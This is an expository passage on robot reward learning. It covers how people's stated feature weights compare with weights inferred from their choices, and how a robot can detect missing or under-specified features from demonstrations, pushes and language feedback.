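Hwang and colleagues adapted the method as a baseline for their experiments with colored cubes. The reasons accompanying their comparisons were sentences with no underlying list of features, so the adapted version could not swap feature values. It kept only the extra loss term, which rewards the model for ranking the two trajectories correctly along the direction of the stated reason. After the colors changed, it got 62% of the picking comparisons right, compared with 60% for the same model without reasons and 82% for Hwang and colleagues' own stricter method.

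The extra term fails because a model can satisfy it and still base the total score on color. The stricter method prevents this by constraining everything outside the stated reason, which is close to assuming that unmentioned features are irrelevant. When Hwang and colleagues removed that constraint, average accuracy on swapped colors fell from 87% to 73%. So for learners prone to causal confusion, knowing which features people leave out may be more useful than knowing which ones they mention.

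In the cube tasks, though, size was the only reason for each choice. Hwang and colleagues also ran two simulated pushing tasks in which several features contributed to each choice and the stated reason named only one. A softer rule, which lets unmentioned features count as long as the named one counts for more, did better in these tasks. When the misleading background colors were swapped, it was right on 79% and 90% of comparisons in the two tasks, against 71% and 76% for the strict rule and 23% and 11% for ordinary comparisons. The strict rule did slightly better on a task that neither version had trained on. These reasons didn't come from people either, so nobody has yet shown which rule better suits the reasons people give.

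A builder can also make the assumption weaker or stronger for each feature. Merker and colleagues ask a language model several times whether a feature is relevant to the task, and the robot applies the "irrelevant" label in proportion to its share of the votes. A 6–4 vote for "irrelevant" counts 60% as much as a unanimous one. A builder could weight a person's silence similarly, giving it less weight if her choices keep depending on features she didn't mention.

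## Checking stated importance against actual choices

The methods so far rely on people knowing, at least roughly, what matters to them. The coffee robot's owner may say she chose trajectory B because of the laptop and be wrong. Once she has made enough choices, the robot can compare the importance she states for each feature with the importance it infers from those choices. A mismatch could mean that she misjudges herself, that the robot has too little data, or that the two numbers measure different things. Psychologists and market researchers have made this comparison for more than fifty years, mostly with stocks, homes and consumer products.

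### How to ask for a weight

Suppose a traveler is choosing between flights that differ in price and travel time. In direct rating, she rates the importance of each on a scale from 0 to 100. This is quick, but she can give both a 90. Point allocation forces a trade-off by giving her 100 points to divide between price and travel time.

In swing weighting, people rate the importance of specific changes. The traveler imagines a flight that costs \$200 more than the cheapest and takes two hours longer than the fastest, and says which fault she would fix first. If she picks the price, that improvement gets 100 points and she rates the other against it. A rating of 40 means that saving two hours is worth 40% as much to her as saving \$200.

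In conjoint analysis, the traveler chooses between complete flights, or rates them, without being asked how important each feature is. A statistical model then finds the weights that best reproduce her answers. Learning a reward from comparisons between trajectories applies the same idea to robots.

Market researchers call weights that people report directly "self-explicated". Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998) describe methods ranging from full-profile conjoint analysis, which shows complete products, to CASEMAP, which is fully self-explicated, with hybrids in between. In one hybrid, people rate attributes directly, and the conjoint questions cover only those they rate most important. Its developers were surprised that the direct ratings alone predicted preferences slightly better than the combination, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Netzer and Srinivasan later proposed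 a web-based version of self-explication that adapts to each respondent.

### A weight needs a range

Suppose the traveler values a dollar at 1 point and an hour at 40, so she would pay up to \$40 to save an hour. Write $v_i$ for the value of one unit of attribute $i$ and $r_i$ for its range, the difference between the best and worst options on offer. The share of importance that belongs to attribute $i$ is

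$$w_i = \frac{v_i r_i}{\sum_j v_j r_j}$$

Her weights then depend on which flights she is looking at.

| Range of flights on offer | Points at stake on price | Points at stake on time | Weight of price | Weight of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$200 and 2 hours | 200 | 80 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| \$50 and 5 hours | 50 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Her preferences are the same in both rows. If she says price matters more to her than time, she is right about the first set of flights and wrong about the second, so the statement means nothing until someone specifies the range.

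Reusing a weight with the wrong range can cause large errors. Suppose a booking program learns weights of 0.71 and 0.29 from the first set of flights and applies them to the second. It treats \$50 as worth 0.71 and five hours as worth 0.29. That makes an hour worth about \$4, so the program would not spend \$5 of her money to save her an hour.

People would avoid this problem if they changed their ratings whenever the range changed, but experiments by von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that people adjust too little. Partial adjustment helps less than one might hope. If the traveler moved her weights halfway from the first row to the second, she would still appear to value an hour at only \$12.

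Swing weighting reduces the problem because it puts the range into the question. The coffee robot should do the same, asking its owner to compare a cup that goes from level to tilted by 30 degrees with a hand that goes from 50 centimeters to 10 centimeters from the laptop. A question about the exchange rate, such as how much she would pay to save an hour, avoids ranges altogether. (The feature-answer model of Basu and colleagues takes account of the range in its own way, since it multiplies each weight by the difference between the two trajectories.)

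Anyone comparing stated with inferred importance has to use the same ranges for both. Otherwise the traveler could report her weights accurately for one set of flights, choose the flight she most prefers from a set with different ranges, and still seem mistaken about what matters to her.

### Evidence that people don't know their weights

Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people explain a judgment by working out a plausible cause for it, rather than by looking back at how they made it, so the explanation is correct only when the real cause happens to be plausible.

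In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passersby said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

The effect of position is less of a problem for reward learning than it seems. Nobody wants stockings because they were on the right, so position doesn't belong in the reward, and a robot can shuffle the order in which it shows trajectories. The reasons people gave are more worrying, because they cited qualities such as knit and sheerness, which didn't differ between the pairs. A learner that accepted such a reason would have given weight to a feature that could not have decided the choice.

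Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that is closer to reward learning because it concerned features of the thing being judged. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counseling job. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would be meeting the reader later. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each fact had affected each judgment. Other women, the observers, never saw the file and predicted how such facts would affect their judgments.

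| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Everyone knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent, so readers could say so without any insight into their own thinking. On the other judgments, their reports still resembled the observers' guesses but had little relation to what had actually influenced the readers.

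The low correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on only five pairs of numbers, one per fact, and a correlation from five points has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The numbers are also group averages. Each woman read only one file, so nobody could calculate how much the spilled coffee had influenced any one woman, and we can't tell from the experiment whether individuals know how much weight they give each fact.

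Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged another limitation, which was that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. However, their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because it is perhaps the most cited work in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental program had continued it.

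### Experts and their stated policies

Studies of experts test individuals more directly. For example, a stockbroker rates many stocks, and the researcher uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce the ratings, then compares those weights with the ones the broker reports. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971. According to Nisbett and Wilson, who quote the review, the studies that allowed a comparison "all found serious discrepancies between subjective and objective relative weights".

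Nisbett and Wilson also noted that nearly all of these studies found some agreement between stated and actual weights. They attributed this to training, because brokers and clinical psychologists are explicitly taught how much each factor should count and could recite those rules without introspection. They suggested testing this by asking each broker what weights a neighboring broker uses, then checking whether that answer predicts the first broker's ratings as well as his own stated weights do.

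For reward learning, it doesn't matter much whether an accurate answer comes from introspection or a remembered rule, since the robot just needs the right weight for the laptop. The source does matter when someone's preferences are unusual, because a report based on common knowledge would describe the average person's preferences instead of theirs.

Part of the disagreement may come from the regression. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) studied how two stockbrokers used 11 factors to rate the growth potential of stocks. Both did substantial configural processing, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. For example, a broker might care about a company's debt only when its earnings are falling. A single weight for debt can't describe this policy, so the broker's stated and fitted weights could differ even if he understands himself perfectly. *Some Conditions Affecting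 the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* fits this explanation. Regression weights reproduced people's judgments best overall, but when people's stated policies were essentially linear, predictions from those policies correlated highly with the regression's predictions.

Researchers can also underestimate people's self-knowledge if they count a factor as unused because its regression weight isn't statistically significant, as some studies do. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* calls this practice dubious because it ignores the chance of missing a real effect. With 50 judgments and a factor that has a true correlation of 0.2 with them, a standard test would miss the factor about 70% of the time. Researchers would then wrongly judge that a broker who correctly said he used the factor lacked self-knowledge.

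Still, bad statistics probably can't explain the whole gap between stated and inferred weights. In *Ingredients of intuitive regression*, people learned to predict one quantity from another, so there was a correct weight to compare their answers with. The weights inferred from their predictions were more accurate than the ones they stated, so they had learned the relationship better than they could describe it.

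### Evidence that they do

The most thorough recent test supports a much more favorable view of people's insight into their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies, each described by nine attributes in a table. Afterward, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and answered questions about how they had combined the attributes. The team recruited 300 people for each of three studies and fitted a model to each person's choices.

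| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and inferred weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who described their method correctly (chance is 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

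The second row matters because about half the participants in the home studies chose by a single attribute, and anyone who could name it got a nearly perfect score. The correlation remained high without those participants.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices by showing each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than people's own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so people seem to know something about their preferences beyond what observers could infer from their choices. That knowledge might come from introspection or from memories of earlier choices, but either would be useful to a reward learner.

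The results also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher value.

But a high correlation doesn't guarantee usable weights. If someone's true weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and she reports 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet a robot that used her numbers would give the third feature seven times its true weight. The team therefore also measured the average gap between stated and inferred weights, both on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for movies. An error of 0.12 would change a weight of 0.9 only slightly but could more than double a weight of 0.1.

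### Why the studies disagree

Morris and colleagues argue that earlier research judged people's self-knowledge unfairly because it assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. In their data, only 40% did. Others looked at one attribute, gave equal weight to every attribute they considered, or chose the option that was better on more attributes. A traveler who uses this last method treats a flight that is \$1 cheaper the same as one that is \$100 cheaper, so a weighted sum will misdescribe her however well she knows herself. Reward learning also usually models people's choices with a weighted sum, so it can make the same mistake.

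The task also made it easier for participants to know their own weights. The table named all nine attributes, the instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they reported their weights right after 100 choices that had shown them the full range of each attribute. The researchers acknowledge that real choices rarely come in tables, and that people may be less aware of attributes that are less explicit. Knowing one's own weights is harder when watching a robot arm than when reading "kitchen quality: good". Displaying the cup's tilt and the distance to the laptop beside each video might make the viewer's task more like the home studies, though nobody seems to have tested this.

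A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less agreement between stated importance and actual choices in a similar task. The 471 participants made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing.

Much of Farber's mismatch could be error in the inferred weights, so it doesn't show that people know nothing about why they eat what they eat. Estimating nine weights from 27 choices is very hard. In simulations, Morris and colleagues needed as many as 100 choices to measure an individual's weights and method accurately. A robot that infers its owner's weights from 20 comparisons has the same problem, so it should not treat a disagreement between those weights and the ones she states as proof that she is wrong.

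People can probably give useful weights for features they can see and name, if the question specifies each feature's range. The case is much weaker for features they don't notice, and for judgments such as liking a person, where common beliefs about the causes can be wrong.

### When choices and statements conflict

Choices have the advantage of showing what a person actually did, but they also reflect slips, habits and the way options are presented. If a traveler always books the flight at the top of the list, a program that learns from her bookings could wrongly infer that she prefers whatever the top flights have in common.

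Fitting a model removes some of the slips. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that linear models fitted to judges' own predictions did better than the judges. One explanation is that the model applies a judge's policy more consistently than the judge does. However, Dawes also argues that linear models with random weights can beat real judges. If so, the success of the fitted models may have little to do with the weights they extracted. The judges were also predicting something that had a correct outcome. The traveler's preferences have no such outcome, and the program is trying to learn the exchange rate between her money and her time.

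If the statement and the choices are both noisy measurements of the same preference, the learner should combine them. Suppose the traveler says an hour is worth \$20, with a standard error of \$10, and her choices imply \$40, with a standard error of \$5. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives the choices four times the weight of the statement, and the combined estimate is \$36. With fewer choices, the standard error of the choice-based estimate would be larger, so the statement would get more weight.

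There may not be a single preference to measure, though. Tversky cited extensive evidence that equivalent ways of asking about a preference produce systematically different answers, and took this to suggest that people partly construct their preferences when asked. If so, more data would make each estimate more precise without making the two agree, and their average might describe a trade-off the person would never endorse.

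Moral choices make this problem harder. Suppose a hospital wants to build a scoring rule from a member of the public's answers about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. She says that a patient's past drinking should not count. But in 40 pairs of patients who are alike in every other listed respect, she picks the one who drank less 32 times. If drinking had no influence on her, she would have picked that patient about 20 times, and 32 or more would be very unlikely.

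A program that predicts her next answer should take drinking into account, but one that allocates kidneys on her behalf should normally follow her statement, in this case, that the factor is unfair. If her choices reflect a prejudice that she rejects, copying them would make that prejudice part of the allocation policy.

But statements about moral questions are also easier to distrust. Morris and colleagues warn that in social choices, people may prefer not to know about their biases, or may hide them to make a good impression. The woman might also have a defensible but unstated reason, such as a belief that heavy drinkers are less likely to survive long with the new kidney. In that case she does want drinking to count, but only as a sign of expected survival, and the hospital should measure survival directly. The program can't tell these cases apart from the 40 answers alone, so it has to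 show her the pattern and ask her to explain it.

### Testing both on held-out choices

A builder can find such conflicts by setting aside some of a person's choices and inferring weights from the rest. The stated weights come from swing questions over the same ranges. The builder then uses each set of weights to predict the held-out choices.

The overall score is not very informative, because both sets of weights predict the same choice for most pairs. Suppose the traveler's statements make an hour worth \$15 and her earlier choices make it worth \$40. Both sets of weights predict that she will pay \$10 more for a flight that is an hour faster, but not \$60 more. They disagree only when the faster flight costs between \$15 and \$40 more.

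Suppose the stated and inferred weights agree on 30 of 40 held-out pairs, and the inferred weights are right on seven of the other ten. Guessing by coin flip would do at least that well 17% of the time. The builder can get stronger evidence by asking about new flights priced in the range where the two sets of weights disagree. If all 40 pairs came from that range and the inferred weights were right on 28 of them, coin flips would do at least as well only about 1% of the time.

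It also helps to repeat some pairs, since no set of weights can predict both answers when a person contradicts herself. If the traveler gives the same answer to a repeated pair 82% of the time, and her slips are independent and equally likely on every pair, she chooses the flight she prefers about 90% of the time. A model that predicts 88% of her answers is then close to the 90% limit, and the builder has little to gain from trying to explain the rest.

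This test favors inferred weights in one respect. The held-out choices reflect the same human habits as the choices the model learned from, so a model that reproduces a bad habit will score well for predicting it. In the kidney example, weights that include drinking would easily score higher, but the hospital would still not know whether to use them.

The builder should therefore show the person the disputed pairs again and ask which answer she stands by, without saying which prediction came from her statement. If she changes her choice, it was probably a slip or a habit, and the learner should use the corrected answer. If she keeps the choice, her stated weight needs revising, starting with the range she had in mind when she gave it. She may also say that an hour matters more at night than during the day, in which case a single weight for time is not enough. Or she may explain that the slower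 flight had a layover in the city where her sister lives, which neither set of weights could account for.

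## Detecting that a feature is missing

The traveler could tell the builder about her sister because the builder asked her about a particular flight. Someone standing next to a robot arm is more likely to push it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes an arm away because it comes too close to her body. The robot measures its distance to the table but not to people. Her push also happens to lower the robot's hand, so the robot learns to carry things closer to the table.

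### How a push changes the wrong weight

To learn from a push, the robot first guesses which path the person wanted. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path she prefers. It then moves its weights by a fraction α of the difference in feature totals:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,[\Phi(\tau_{pushed}) - \Phi(\tau_{planned})]$$

(Bobu and colleagues work with costs instead of rewards, which reverses the sign.)

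Suppose height above the table is the only feature, its weight is 0, and the heights along the planned path add up to 6.0 meters. The woman pushes the arm sideways, and the total for the bent path is 5.6 meters. With α at 0.5, the weight becomes −0.2. The robot now prefers low paths, although she doesn't care about height. If the hand gets too low, she has to push it back up, and the robot learns from that push too. Bobu and colleagues call this unintended learning. In one of their examples, a person kept correcting the angle of a cup, but the robot could measure only the cup's height, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

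An earlier method by Bajcsy and colleagues updates only the feature that changed most. This reduced unintended learning, according to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026). But if the right feature isn't among the specified features, the method updates a wrong one.

### A low β as an alarm

Most methods fix the rationality coefficient β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the weights. For a demonstration τ, the robot updates a joint belief:

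$$b'(\theta, \beta) \propto P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta)\; b(\theta, \beta)$$

As a small example, take a robot that measures only distance from the laptop and an arm that can follow five paths, with totals of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the owner wants distance (θ = 1), the noisily rational model gives these probabilities:

| β | She demonstrates the path with total 4 | She demonstrates the path with total 2 |
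|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 64% | 9% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 2 in a billion |

The path with total 4 is strong evidence for a high β. A β near zero best explains the middle path. Reversing the sign of the weight doesn't explain it any better, because the middle path is just as mediocre for someone who wants the cup near the laptop. If the robot starts out considering the three values of β equally likely, it assigns 70% probability to β = 0.01 after one demonstration of the middle path and 93% after three. An owner who only wants the cup kept away from her own body might well choose the middle path.

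The robot concludes that a feature is missing only if the most likely β is below a threshold for every set of weights. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1 to separate β from the scale of the weights. Exact calculation is impossible for a real robot arm, so they compare each demonstration with 1,500 sampled paths and consider 19 weight vectors and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

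In a test of this, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred a high β and the right weights from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot didn't measure, its belief spread over all the weights and settled on the lowest values of β.

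### Measuring wasted effort

The joint belief takes too long to compute while someone is pushing the robot's arm, so for pushes Bobu and colleagues compare the effort the person applied with the least effort that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wanted the robot's hand lower would probably push down. If they push mostly sideways and the hand drops a little, they probably wanted something that the known features don't capture.

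Write $u$ for the torques she applied to the joints and $u^*$ for the smallest torques with the same effect on the features. The probability of her push is then roughly proportional to

$$\beta^{k/2} \exp\!\big(-\beta \lambda\,[\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2]\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of joints and λ says how much people mind effort. The first factor favors a high β and the second penalizes it for wasted effort. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives the best estimate:

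$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

Without the constant $k/2\lambda$, a push with a squared effort of 4 scores 1/(4 − 3.8) = 5 if the minimum was 3.8, and 1/(4 − 1), or about 0.33, if the minimum was 1. When the features change in proportion to the push, the push is about 13 degrees from the most direct one in the first case and 60 degrees in the second.

The score also depends on how hard she pushes, which seems like a weakness. Doubling the force quadruples both efforts, so the well-aimed push now has an effort of 16 against a minimum of 15.2 and scores only 1.25. A gentle push that is 60 degrees off, with an effort of 0.4 against a minimum of 0.1, scores higher, at 3.3. The ratio of minimum to actual effort would stay at 0.95 for the well-aimed push and 0.25 for the other, however hard she pushed.

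Next, the robot turns the score into a probability $p$ that its features explain the push, and multiplies the weight update by $p$. At $p = 0.25$, the woman's sideways push would move the height weight to −0.05 instead of −0.2. The probability also depends on how much the known features changed. The method treats accidental changes as small random noise, so a very large change brings $p$ close to 1 even when the score is low. A hard shove about a missing feature could therefore still give a known feature the wrong weight.

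### Did it reduce unintended learning?

To calibrate the scores, Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to push the robot to correct its hand's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. They then recalculated the scores with different features removed from the robot's list. Pushes scored significantly higher when the feature being corrected was on the list (p = 0.0017), though those scores varied widely. Pushes to correct a removed feature scored close to zero, yet they changed the remaining features enough to mislead an ordinary learner. The more than 500 scores come from only 12 people, and many reuse the same push.

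In the main user study, 12 participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. Each participant saw the desired motion beforehand and taught the robot with both methods.

| Estimating β, compared with a fixed β | Feature missing | Feature known |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the arm's feature totals and the desired ones | Smaller (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
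| Total distance the weights moved during learning | Shorter (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |

Unintended learning fell when the feature was missing, with no clear downside when it was known. The papers show the reduction only in bar charts, without percentages.

Participants also noticed less unintended learning (p = 0.0046, though the reported degrees of freedom imply about 0.02). They did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle still holds the cup at the wrong angle. The 2018 and 2020 papers report the same statistics, so they describe the same study.

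### Other reasons for a low β

A low score means only that the push was an inefficient way to change the known features. The person may have pushed clumsily, or a feature may be missing. Repeated pushes might distinguish the two, since clumsy pushes should scatter around the direct line, while someone protecting her body should keep pushing the same way.

The robot may also have the right feature but compute it with the wrong formula. In the demonstrations, the table feature summed the hand's distance from the table over the whole path. Under that formula, the best path drops the hand to the table immediately and slides it along, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and left the weights uncertain. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot inferred the right weights and a reasonably high β.

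Finally, the model of the person may be wrong. The effort formula counts torque on every joint equally, but someone sitting beside the table may be unable to push straight down. Her pushes would be off in the same direction every time, as they would be if a feature were missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these two cases. A builder could ask her to correct a feature that the robot already has. If the score is still low, the model of how she pushes is probably wrong.

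Some errors in the model of the person are harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a model robust if every reward the learner could infer with it is equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand. A model that assumes β = 1 when it is 2 is robust in this sense, because the error changes only the scale of the learned weights. A model that is wrong about the direction in which people push may not be robust.

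### When β stays high

The more dangerous error is failing to detect a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues repeated the experiment in which people kept the cup away from their bodies, but had them start from a different position. Some of the paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot concluded from one of them, with high confidence, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

The robot detects no problem in this case because one of its available rewards explains the demonstration well. It would carry coffee past the owner's sleeve as long as the laptop was safe.

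Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 combined, β was lower than when people were avoiding the laptop, but the belief still leaned toward the laptop. In the five-path example, a single demonstration of the middle path is such strong evidence against β = 10 that it takes about 40 demonstrations of the path with total 4 to make β = 10 as likely as β = 1 again. Varying the starting position and object placement is therefore more useful than collecting more demonstrations of the same kind.

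A larger feature space makes a missing feature more likely to go undetected. Detection requires a low β for every available reward, so each additional reward increases the chance that a wrong one fits the data. A neural network that learns from raw input can represent so many rewards that one of them will fit almost any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem, and the only remedy they see is more data with greater variety.

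The kind of correction used in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* could reduce the ambiguity. The person changes the surroundings while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only the object that moved can explain the correction. This could distinguish the laptop from the owner's body as the cause, but moving objects seems unlikely to reveal a preference about the cup's tilt.

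### Choosing the threshold

The value of β that indicates a missing feature varies between robots, so Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations, including some that the robot's features can't explain. The number of demonstrations also matters. In the laptop experiment, β peaked at about 100 for one good demonstration but at about 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. A threshold of 3 would have raised a false alarm on the combined data.

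For pushes, the builder needs examples with a known purpose for every feature, because people often change several features by accident and the method scores each one separately. The builder also has to choose how much random change to expect in the known features when a push is about something else. If this setting is far too high or too low, the robot accepts every push. Bobu and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the setting.

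The calibration also leaves out how often pushes in ordinary use are about missing features. Bobu and colleagues start from even odds. If a score of 0.33 is three times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones, the robot will assign a 75% probability that a push with that score was about a missing feature. If only one push in ten is about a missing feature, the correct probability is 25%.

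Whether 25% justifies an alarm depends on what the robot does next. If it stops and asks the owner to teach it the feature, a false alarm wastes her time. If learning something false is five times as bad as asking a needless question, the robot should ask whenever the probability that a feature is missing is above one in six. If the robot instead ignores the push, a false alarm means she has to push again.

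### How much a missing feature can cost

A robot can lack a feature that hardly matters. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much reward could depend on what the learner can't see. They scale the true weights $w^*$ to length 1 and describe the learner's view with a matrix $A$, which in the simplest case deletes some features. The teaching risk is

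$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\ \|v\| \le 1} w^* \cdot v$$

Here $v$ is a change in the features that the learner cannot see, and ρ is the most reward that such a change can add per unit of length. The coffee owner's weights of (1, 2) become (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to unit length. A robot without the laptop feature has a teaching risk of 0.89, and one without the uprightness feature has a risk of 0.45.

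If the learner matches the teacher's feature totals to within ε in its own view, its loss of true reward is less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho D$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the most that $A$ can shrink a visible difference (1 if it only deletes features). When no feature is missing, ρ is zero and a close match guarantees good performance, as in Abbeel and Ng's result. With $D = 2$ and a perfect match, the coffee robot could still lose up to 1.8 without the laptop feature, or 0.9 without uprightness.

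Better demonstrations don't solve this and can make the worst case worse. Haug and colleagues give the example of five cells in a row with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before scaling), where the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. A perfect teacher goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, for an average reward of 0.75. A learner that does the same at the left-hand end matches the teacher perfectly, from what it can observe, but averages −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, she earns only 0.25, but the worst matching policy earns −0.25.

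Their theory partly supports using β to detect a missing feature. They prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, the behavior that is best under the true reward looks imperfect under every reward the learner can represent. The proof assumes that the achievable feature totals form a region with a smooth boundary. With a limited set of paths, the region has corners, and one path can be best for both the laptop and the owner's body. Even when the assumption holds, the imperfection may be too small to distinguish from noise.

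The robot can't calculate the teaching risk because it doesn't know the true weights, but a teacher who knows them can use the risk to decide which feature to teach first. In simulated grids with 100 features, Haug and colleagues had a teacher repeatedly choose, from 70 teachable features, the one that reduced the risk most. Learners taught this way did better than those taught randomly chosen features, and almost as well as when the teacher simulated how the learner would perform after being taught each candidate. However, learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high.

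### Checking the feature list with a language model

Some newer methods don't estimate β. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the robot plans its best path under the current reward and compares it with the owner's demonstration. If the two differ by more than a threshold, a language model receives both paths and proposes the feature most likely to explain the difference. The robot then relearns its weights and checks again.

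In simulation, the team measured that difference with the true features, which a real robot doesn't have. They say the ideal check would be a person judging whether the robot behaves as desired. Comparing paths also misses the same cases as β. If the best path for avoiding the laptop matches a demonstration meant to protect the owner's body, the comparison won't reveal the missing feature.

A person's words can show that a feature is missing even when the path doesn't. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the owner comments on what the robot did, and a language model outputs yes or no for whether the current features cover her comment. If the only features are the table and the laptop, they don't cover "Keep the cup away from me," no matter how far the path was from the laptop.

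This check doesn't require a model of effort, but it requires an owner who can say what is wrong. The language model also answers only yes or no, so the builder can't set a confidence threshold. If the language model wrongly classifies the owner's comment as covered by the laptop feature, the robot's list of features stays incomplete.

The method also assumes that a comment is about which features matter, not how much they matter. If the owner says "farther from the laptop" to a robot that already measures that distance, the robot needs better information about that feature's weight, not a new feature. Merker and colleagues approach this problem by identifying the features on which the person gave too little guidance and asking about those.

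## Finding known features that the data leave undetermined

The coffee robot already measures distance to the laptop. If that distance varies widely across the owner's demonstrations, she may not care about it, or she may not have been watching it. The demonstrations can't distinguish these explanations because they determine only $\beta_i\theta_i$, the product of her attention $\beta_i$ and the feature's weight $\theta_i$.

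An ordinary learner treats both cases as indifference. For example, a robot may carry an inattentive owner's coffee over her keyboard. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues use the spread of the demonstrations to look for such features, then ask the person about them.

### Measuring the spread

Someone who cares about a feature and watches it tends to produce similar values each time. The robot therefore computes the variance of each feature over $n$ demonstrations:

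$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(\Phi_i(\tau_j) - \bar\Phi_i\big)^2$$

To learn what counts as a high variance, Merker and colleagues simulate one demonstrator for each possible subset of the features (16 subsets for four features). Each demonstrator gives 20 demonstrations, with β set to 80 for the features it attends to and 0 for the rest. They draw ten of the 20 at random and compute the variances, repeating this 500 times. This gives two reference distributions of variances for the laptop, one from demonstrators who attended to it and one from those who ignored it.

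Both turn out to be roughly chi-squared, the shape that sample variances follow when the underlying values come from a bell curve. If the typical variance is $v_a$ with attention and $v_u$ without, a scaled chi-squared model gives these odds that the person did not attend:

$$\Big(\frac{v_a}{v_u}\Big)^{(n-1)/2} \exp\!\Big(\frac{(n-1)\,s^2}{2}\Big[\frac{1}{v_a} - \frac{1}{v_u}\Big]\Big)$$

Suppose $v_a = 1$, $v_u = 4$, and the robot observes a variance of 3 over ten demonstrations. The first factor is 1/512 and the second is about 25,000, so the odds are about 49 to 1 that she did not attend to the laptop. With only three demonstrations, the same variance would be weak evidence.

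| Observed variance | Odds of "unattended", 3 demonstrations | Odds of "unattended", 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1.9 | 1 to 18 |
| 2 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 1 | 49 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 to 1 | 1,400 to 1 |

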